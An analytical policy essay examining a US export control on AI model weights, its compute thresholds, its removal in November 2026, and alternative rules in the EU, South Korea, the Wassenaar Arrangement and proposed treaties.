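If the weights control had remained in force, Grok 4 would almost certainly have needed a licence, since xAI kept its weights private and its estimated total is five times the threshold. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have needed one if Nesov's guess is close. The largest models from OpenAI and Google probably would have too, if Sacks's figure applies to them. Most of Anthropic's other 2026 models would have been exempt unless the synthetic-data provision applied.

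The moving threshold makes the answer much less certain. BIS would have replaced 10^26 operations with the compute needed to match the best open model if that was higher.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a very good model in late 2026, and others could match it with 10^25 operations using published methods of the time. If BIS used that number directly, L would be 10^25 and the threshold would stay at 10^26. But BIS had also said that better methods should not lower L, so it could have used the number of operations the same model would have taken in January 2025. If methods improve sixfold a year, that number is about 3 × 10^26, and the threshold would have tripled. By Nesov's guess, Fable 5 would then have been right at the threshold.

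BIS never had to choose between these readings, and Grok 4 would have needed a licence under both. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at hacking, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so GLM-5.3, which is free to download, should be well ahead of it, at least at hacking. This would not have exempted Grok 4 from the licence requirement, because BIS compared models by operations and not by ability.

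### Did open models make the control pointless?

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including the people BIS wanted to keep away from American weights. DeepSeek's earlier model R1 was also closing in on American models released only months before it, according to Epoch AI (2026). If a nearly equal model is always free to download, a critic can fairly ask what requiring a licence for the closed one achieves.

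It achieves a delay of about half a year, at least for hacking. BIS had promised only a delay, and six months is a useful one. Between June and November 2026, the score of Anthropic's best public model on the company's capability index rose by 9.5 points. The score rose by 10.5 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were released about eight months apart.

How much the delay is worth depends on who is trying to get the model. The control would only have postponed the danger from a terrorist group that needs help with a known technique, because the group can use an open model once it is good enough, and American licensing won't stop Z.ai from publishing one. A government trying to break into well-defended networks has good reason to steal the latest weights even if it already has a decent model of its own, because the defenders may already have used the newest models to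 find and fix the flaws that a six-month-old model can find.

Open models would therefore have made the control pointless for weaker closed models like Grok 4, but not for the few at the frontier. BIS had meant its exemption to free the weaker models from the control, but it would have done so reliably only if it had been based on a comparison of models' abilities.

### Moving the number

The simplest fix is to change the figure, but supporters of compute thresholds disagree on whether to raise or lower it. Epoch AI warned in its 2025 projection that regulators would have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic (2026) proposed lowering it to 10^25 in its June policy framework, with a government review at least once a year.

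Views on the threshold differ because "the models that matter" can mean two things. The threshold should rise with the largest training runs if the phrase means the most advanced models of the day, but fall if it means any model able to help with a biological weapon, because reaching that ability takes fewer operations every year. BIS justified the control by dangerous abilities, but let the threshold rise as open models were trained with more operations.

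Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help only briefly. At sixfold a year, efficiency gains cancel a tenfold cut in about 15 months, so by April 2026 a threshold of 10^25 would have covered models of roughly the same capability as 10^26 did in January 2025. BIS also chose 10^26 partly because equivalents of smaller models were already available abroad, and Chinese open models have since added to them. A lower threshold would therefore cover many closed models that nobody needs to steal, because they could use an open equivalent instead.

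It would also reach smaller companies. Sacks complained in October that a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic's June framework handles this well for start-ups by covering a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test also captures the experiments that Kaplan says a single model's total leaves out. But it would be an odd fit for the Commerce Control List, which generally describes items by their technical properties, not their makers' finances.

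Heim and Koessler discuss another possibility, *effective compute*, which adjusts the number of operations for how efficient the methods are. A December 2026 run of 3 × 10^24 operations would then count as 10^26 in January 2025 terms. But officials would have to know how efficient each developer's secret methods are. The obvious way to find out is to test the finished model, and they might as well then use the test result instead of an effective-compute figure.

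### Testing the model

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers use pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how fast they advance. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so it is a better guide to ability than the number of operations. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, so GPT-4.5 looks more advanced than o3 by this measure. Developers can also deliberately make their loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of the main run, with little harm to the finished product. And a limit on loss might push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe.

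Loss would be especially awkward to use in export law. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different datasets, so a regulator could not compare the two companies' figures without making them use the same text.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including its general ability and whether it can evade monitoring. Anthropic's framework likewise allows for adding a capability threshold to the compute threshold later, because the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall. An export control could use the same combination. A developer whose model exceeded a low compute threshold would test it before sending the weights abroad. The developer would need a licence only if the model was clearly better than the best open model at something dangerous,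 such as hacking or weapons design. Small companies would seldom have to test anything, and Grok 4 could probably be exported without a licence.

The plan's main weakness is that the developer would want a low score. It could test carelessly, or use prompts that don't bring out the model's full ability. Kaplan answers a similar worry by saying that a company can't easily make its model look less capable without selling a worse product or lying to auditors. That holds better for general ability than for weapons design, where few customers would notice if the model did badly. To measure ability in weapons design, BIS would need testers who don't work for the exporter.

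## What the loss means for compute triggers across borders

A law with a compute threshold binds only those the government can enforce it against, whatever the threshold is. California and New York both use 10^26 operations in laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires permission to copy a model to another country or binds a foreign company that receives the copy.

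A government can try to extend a compute trigger beyond its borders by setting conditions for selling in its market, requiring licenses for exports, or agreeing with other governments to apply the same rule. ECCN 4E091 was an attempt at export licensing.

### Selling, sending and agreeing

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

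Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's sale. A developer can't avoid its duties by publishing the weights, as it could under ECCN 4E091, because the same duties apply to open models above the threshold. The threshold is only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can add a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

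South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same threshold as the US control, 10^26 operations. It applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect Korean users or markets, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. Operators of systems trained with at least that much compute may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry. Compute alone may not be enough to trigger these duties, since the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists further criteria, including state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A foreign company with no Korean office may have to appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry, for instance if it has a million daily users in Korea. The ministry is generally deferring fines for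 at least a year.

A developer can avoid either law by staying out of the market, and a government that steals a model has nothing on sale there.

ECCN 4E091 applied to anyone who sent the weights, including a foreign company passing on a copy it had received. The duty arose only when the weights were about to be moved, so a developer that kept its model at home needed no licence, however large the model was. BIS could have punished violations with US penalties, which are a much greater threat to a company with American staff or suppliers than to one without. The law firm Steptoe noted that under the May 2025 guidance, BIS may also blacklist foreign companies that train models for Chinese parties if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if the companies broke no export rule.

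An agreement between states binds governments, and a developer has no obligations under it until its own government writes the trigger into law. Each government also enforces the rule against its own companies. If one government stops enforcing it, the others can complain, carry out inspections if the agreement allows them, or leave. Such an agreement is attractive because it could cover both American and Chinese developers, including those that don't sell in Europe.

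### A copy in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a California developer has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, about what one outsider estimates for Claude Fable 5. It copies the weights to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi to serve customers in the Gulf. Suppose first that BIS is enforcing the 2025 rule, the January 2026 deadline for the security standards has passed, and no open model has raised the threshold above 3 × 10^26.

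The copy is an export, but under exception AIA the developer does not need to apply for a licence if the facility meets the security standards. Some of these standards matter more in the Gulf than in Ireland. The operator needs procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering. It also has to log how people use the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also required operators to give the highest federal confidentiality rating to both the weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training". In that respect the standards were broader than ECCN 4E091, which covered weights but not training techniques.

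A copy for an Emirati bank would need a licence, with denial presumed, even if the developer first compressed or fine-tuned the model.

The copy to Abu Dhabi is still an export, but ECCN 4E091, the entry that required a licence for it, was removed on 19 November 2026. The weights remain subject to the EAR. Harvard Law Review's essay on Fable reasons that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, and unlisted technology is EAR99. This classification follows from the general structure of the regulations, and a developer that wants certainty can ask BIS to classify its model. A specialised model might still fall under another entry, for example if its developer trained it to design missiles.

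The main restrictions on EAR99 items are in part 744 of the EAR and in sanctions law, and they depend on who receives the item and what it will be used for. The developer still needs a licence if it knows the weights will go to a programme for weapons of mass destruction, to the military intelligence services of countries such as China, or to most companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. But these provisions don't specify how an ordinary recipient must guard the weights.

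The developer needs a licence to send one advanced chip to an ordinary software company in Shanghai, but apparently doesn't need one to send that company the weights of its best model.

| What the developer does | 2025 rule as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights to its own servers in Abu Dhabi | No application, but the facility must meet the security standards | No licence and no security standard for weights |
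| Gives a copy to an Emirati bank | Licence needed, with denial presumed | No licence unless a control on the user or use applies |
| Sends a copy to an ordinary company in Shanghai | Licence needed, with denial presumed | No licence unless a control on the user or use applies |
| Publishes the weights | No licence | No licence |

Few developers would want to send their best weights to Shanghai, and the Commerce Secretary could stop one that did by sending it a letter. Mayer Brown says the June 2026 order covered any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Anthropic's two models, so it would have covered a copy in Abu Dhabi too. In a letter that month, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, House members asked whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers, and whether it would hold public rulemaking before applying such a control generally. Apart from that order,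 export law on AI is again mostly about chips, which Lawfare describes as "nearly the whole" of export law's application to AI.

The Treasury could also sanction particular recipients. But Congress has barred it from using the main sanctions statute to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include Fable, according to the Harvard essay.

### Security terms attached to chips

Chip licences are now the most likely source of security terms for a data centre in the Gulf. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restored licence requirements for Country Group D:4, which includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. BIS can therefore require guards or staff vetting before it approves a shipment to the developer's data centre, much as the department set security terms for G42 and Humain. An agreement with the Emirati government can add promises, but they bind the developer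 only if BIS or a business partner writes them into a licence or contract.

Security terms written for chips protect model weights only indirectly. If BIS requires guards around a building full of Nvidia chips, those guards also protect any model running there. But if the developer moves the weights to older machines in another building, the terms probably won't cover them.

The gap is bigger in Malaysia. US companies don't need a licence to equip their own data centres there, so BIS has no licence to which it could attach conditions. A closed model in a US company's Malaysian data centre may therefore have less protection under US law than one in Abu Dhabi, even though BIS singled out Malaysia as a diversion risk. The separate limit of 12,000,000 TPP on computing services for Chinese companies applies in both places, but it restricts whom the data centre serves and doesn't require it to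 protect the weights.

### No customs check

A crate of chips has to pass through customs, but a file of weights doesn't. A model the size of Llama 3.1, at 810 gigabytes, would take about 11 minutes to send over a line carrying 10 gigabits a second:

810 × 8 ÷ 10 = 648 seconds

Cloud companies send encrypted data between their own sites all day, so an outsider would have trouble telling this file from a routine backup.

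Encryption also makes it harder to say when the export happens, because sending a properly encrypted file doesn't count as an export. But the servers in Abu Dhabi need the key to run the model, and the 2025 rule's licence requirement would probably have applied once they received it. An inspector would then have had to trace the key, which is far smaller than the weights and even easier to send.

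BIS might never have learned of the copy in Abu Dhabi, because Exception AIA didn't require the developer to report it. The developer had to keep records, which BIS could demand, and the facility had its annual outside assessment. These checks work well enough on a company that wants to obey the law. But someone who secretly sends a copy to a friend abroad doesn't record it, so BIS would have depended on informants or the developer's own monitoring to detect the transfer.

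A thief doesn't apply for a licence at all. Against theft, only the security standards could have helped, and they covered only copies abroad.

Governments find it harder to enforce rules about where model weights are stored than rules about chips or models on sale, because officials have much less to inspect. BIS required trusted data centres to account for their advanced chips at each facility twice a year, and the November 2026 rule again relies on counting chips. The European Commission can see which models are on sale.

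### Was the loss serious?

One view is that the removal took away the only security requirement that travelled with the weights. Under ECCN 4E091, each new holder abroad needed either a licence or a facility that met the standards, even if the model had been fine-tuned or compressed. A law that binds only the original developer doesn't cover anyone who later obtains a copy. BIS had also used the entry to regulate cloud computing. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, an export lawyer's article published in the National Law Review days after the May 2025 announcement, argues that the entry had closed a gap through which Chinese companies could rent American chips to train models, and that BIS was reopening it before it had a replacement rule.

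BIS has since closed much of that gap for data centres abroad, but apparently not for those in the United States. With red flag 28 and ECCN 4E091 gone, a Chinese company's subsidiary that trains a closed model on rented chips in Virginia can generally send the weights to its parent in Shanghai without a licence.

A US developer that sells a model in Europe has to protect it under the EU AI Act, and that duty isn't limited to servers in Europe. Developers can meet the requirement by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its safety and security chapter. Like the BIS rule, the code lifts the security commitment once a better model is free to download, but it compares the models' abilities instead of the number of operations used to train them.

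The European duty is vaguer than the American standards. It calls for "adequate" cybersecurity, not a 15-minute response to intruders, and the Commission would struggle to inspect a server hall in Abu Dhabi. The duty also binds the company that provides the model, so it does little about an Emirati bank that keeps a copy on a badly protected machine. The United States has therefore given up a duty that applied to each successive holder of the weights, though American developers still have other legal reasons to protect theirs.

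A sceptic would reply that all this existed only on paper, because the department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule eight months before the security standards were due to apply. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect weights that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, and on this view most of them keep the weights in the United States anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their models on US servers, so users abroad can access the models but the weights "never leave US territory".

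BIS had never enforced a security standard for the weights, so no copy lost that protection on 19 November. But some closed weights are already held abroad. Amazon and Microsoft offer closed models from data centres in Europe and Asia, which have to hold the weights to run the models. BIS expected more of this in 2025, and the large data centres planned for the Gulf will make local copies more useful.

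Developers' self-interest also can't fully replace a rule. A developer whose weights are stolen loses sales and reputation, but if the thief uses the model to hack a hospital, the hospital is harmed too, and the developer has little reason to consider that harm when it sets its security budget. RAND also listed breaches at well-defended organisations, which suggests that even strong security can fail. The rule's withdrawal has done little harm so far, but it leaves the United States without a ready-made standard to enforce if developers start storing their best models in riskier places.

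Opponents of unilateral controls can go further and call the removal a gain. They can argue that the control would have forced American developers to refuse customers while their rivals kept selling. In their view, those customers would have turned to Chinese models, and the United States would have lost both the sales and any influence over security.

Many foreign rivals of American companies would have faced the same licence requirement through the foreign direct product rule. The control wouldn't have covered a Chinese developer using only Chinese chips made without US technology, or anyone who published their weights. The exception for published weights is large because China's best-known models are open.

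The rule would have cost American companies little, because they mainly sell access to their models, which it did not restrict. The argument that it would have lost them business holds only for customers outside the listed countries that needed their own copy and could download a Chinese model instead. The government could have amended the rule to approve well-guarded copies for those customers instead of dropping the security standards for everyone.

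Market-access rules have less of this problem. A Chinese developer that sells a large model in the EU has the same duties there as an American one, so a customer in Warsaw can't escape the law by choosing a different supplier.

### Will other governments use compute triggers?

South Korea's decree uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It took effect on 22 January 2026, eight months after the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This is good evidence that a government can still find the threshold useful after Washington has dropped it. South Korea may also have found it easy to adopt. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* points out that the figure is ten times the European one and argues that very few models will ever meet it.

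Other governments also have little reason to treat the rule's withdrawal as evidence against compute thresholds. Most of the objections concerned chip caps and the ranking of allies, and the department gave no reason specific to weights when it abandoned the rule. The episode is more useful to other governments as a warning about ranking allies.

The prospects are worse for another *export* trigger. American companies hold most of the leading closed weights, so a French licence requirement would mainly bind French developers such as Mistral. France would have trouble explaining to them why they need permission that OpenAI doesn't. The withdrawal probably discourages other governments from adopting export triggers, because any that did so now would be acting alone.

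The obvious place for countries to act together is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology to control. The lists aren't binding in themselves. Each member puts them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Members have controlled fast computers by their performance for decades, and have repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary machines improved. Those limits measure the capacity of a machine, though, not the total computation used to train a model.

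A Wassenaar entry for weights would face several obstacles:

- Members decide by consensus, and Russia is a member. It could block any control aimed at its own access to AI.
- China is not a member, so its developers would be free to export.
- The lists exclude technology in the public domain, which would probably leave open weights uncontrolled, as they were under ECCN 4E091.

The group has also struggled to control intangible goods. In 2013 members agreed to control certain software for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording would also cover the tools they used to find and report flaws. The United States negotiated changes and didn't put its own version into force until 2022. Controlling model weights would raise a similar problem, because the same model can help both attackers and defenders.

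Governments that want to avoid a Russian veto can adopt matching controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States did this in September 2024 for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and let exporters ship many of these items without a licence to countries with equivalent rules. The same approach could work for model weights, with easier access for countries that control onward transfers and require good security. BIS offered Poland no such path in 2025. The United States would first have to restore its own control on weights, because it no longer has a licence requirement to relax.

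Some proposals for wider agreements set much lower compute triggers. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. The ban would start at a hundredth of BIS's threshold and would have prevented DeepSeek from training V3. The threshold is this low because the treaty is meant to stop anyone from building more capable models, whereas BIS wanted only to control where a few of them went. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would let developers do more with each permitted operation.

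Other initiatives do not use a compute threshold. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former officials launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither can license or restrict a model.

Red lines that ban particular abilities don't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but checking them requires access to the models, which governments may refuse to give foreign inspectors. A limit on training is more practical to verify because large clusters of chips, which need buildings and a great deal of electricity, are easier to check.

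Neither a treaty on training nor a market-access rule would stop a company from sending a finished model abroad. If the developer in California had trained its model before a treaty took effect, it could copy the weights to Abu Dhabi without any further training. Governments that wanted to control such copies would still need a rule about transfers and a way to detect them.
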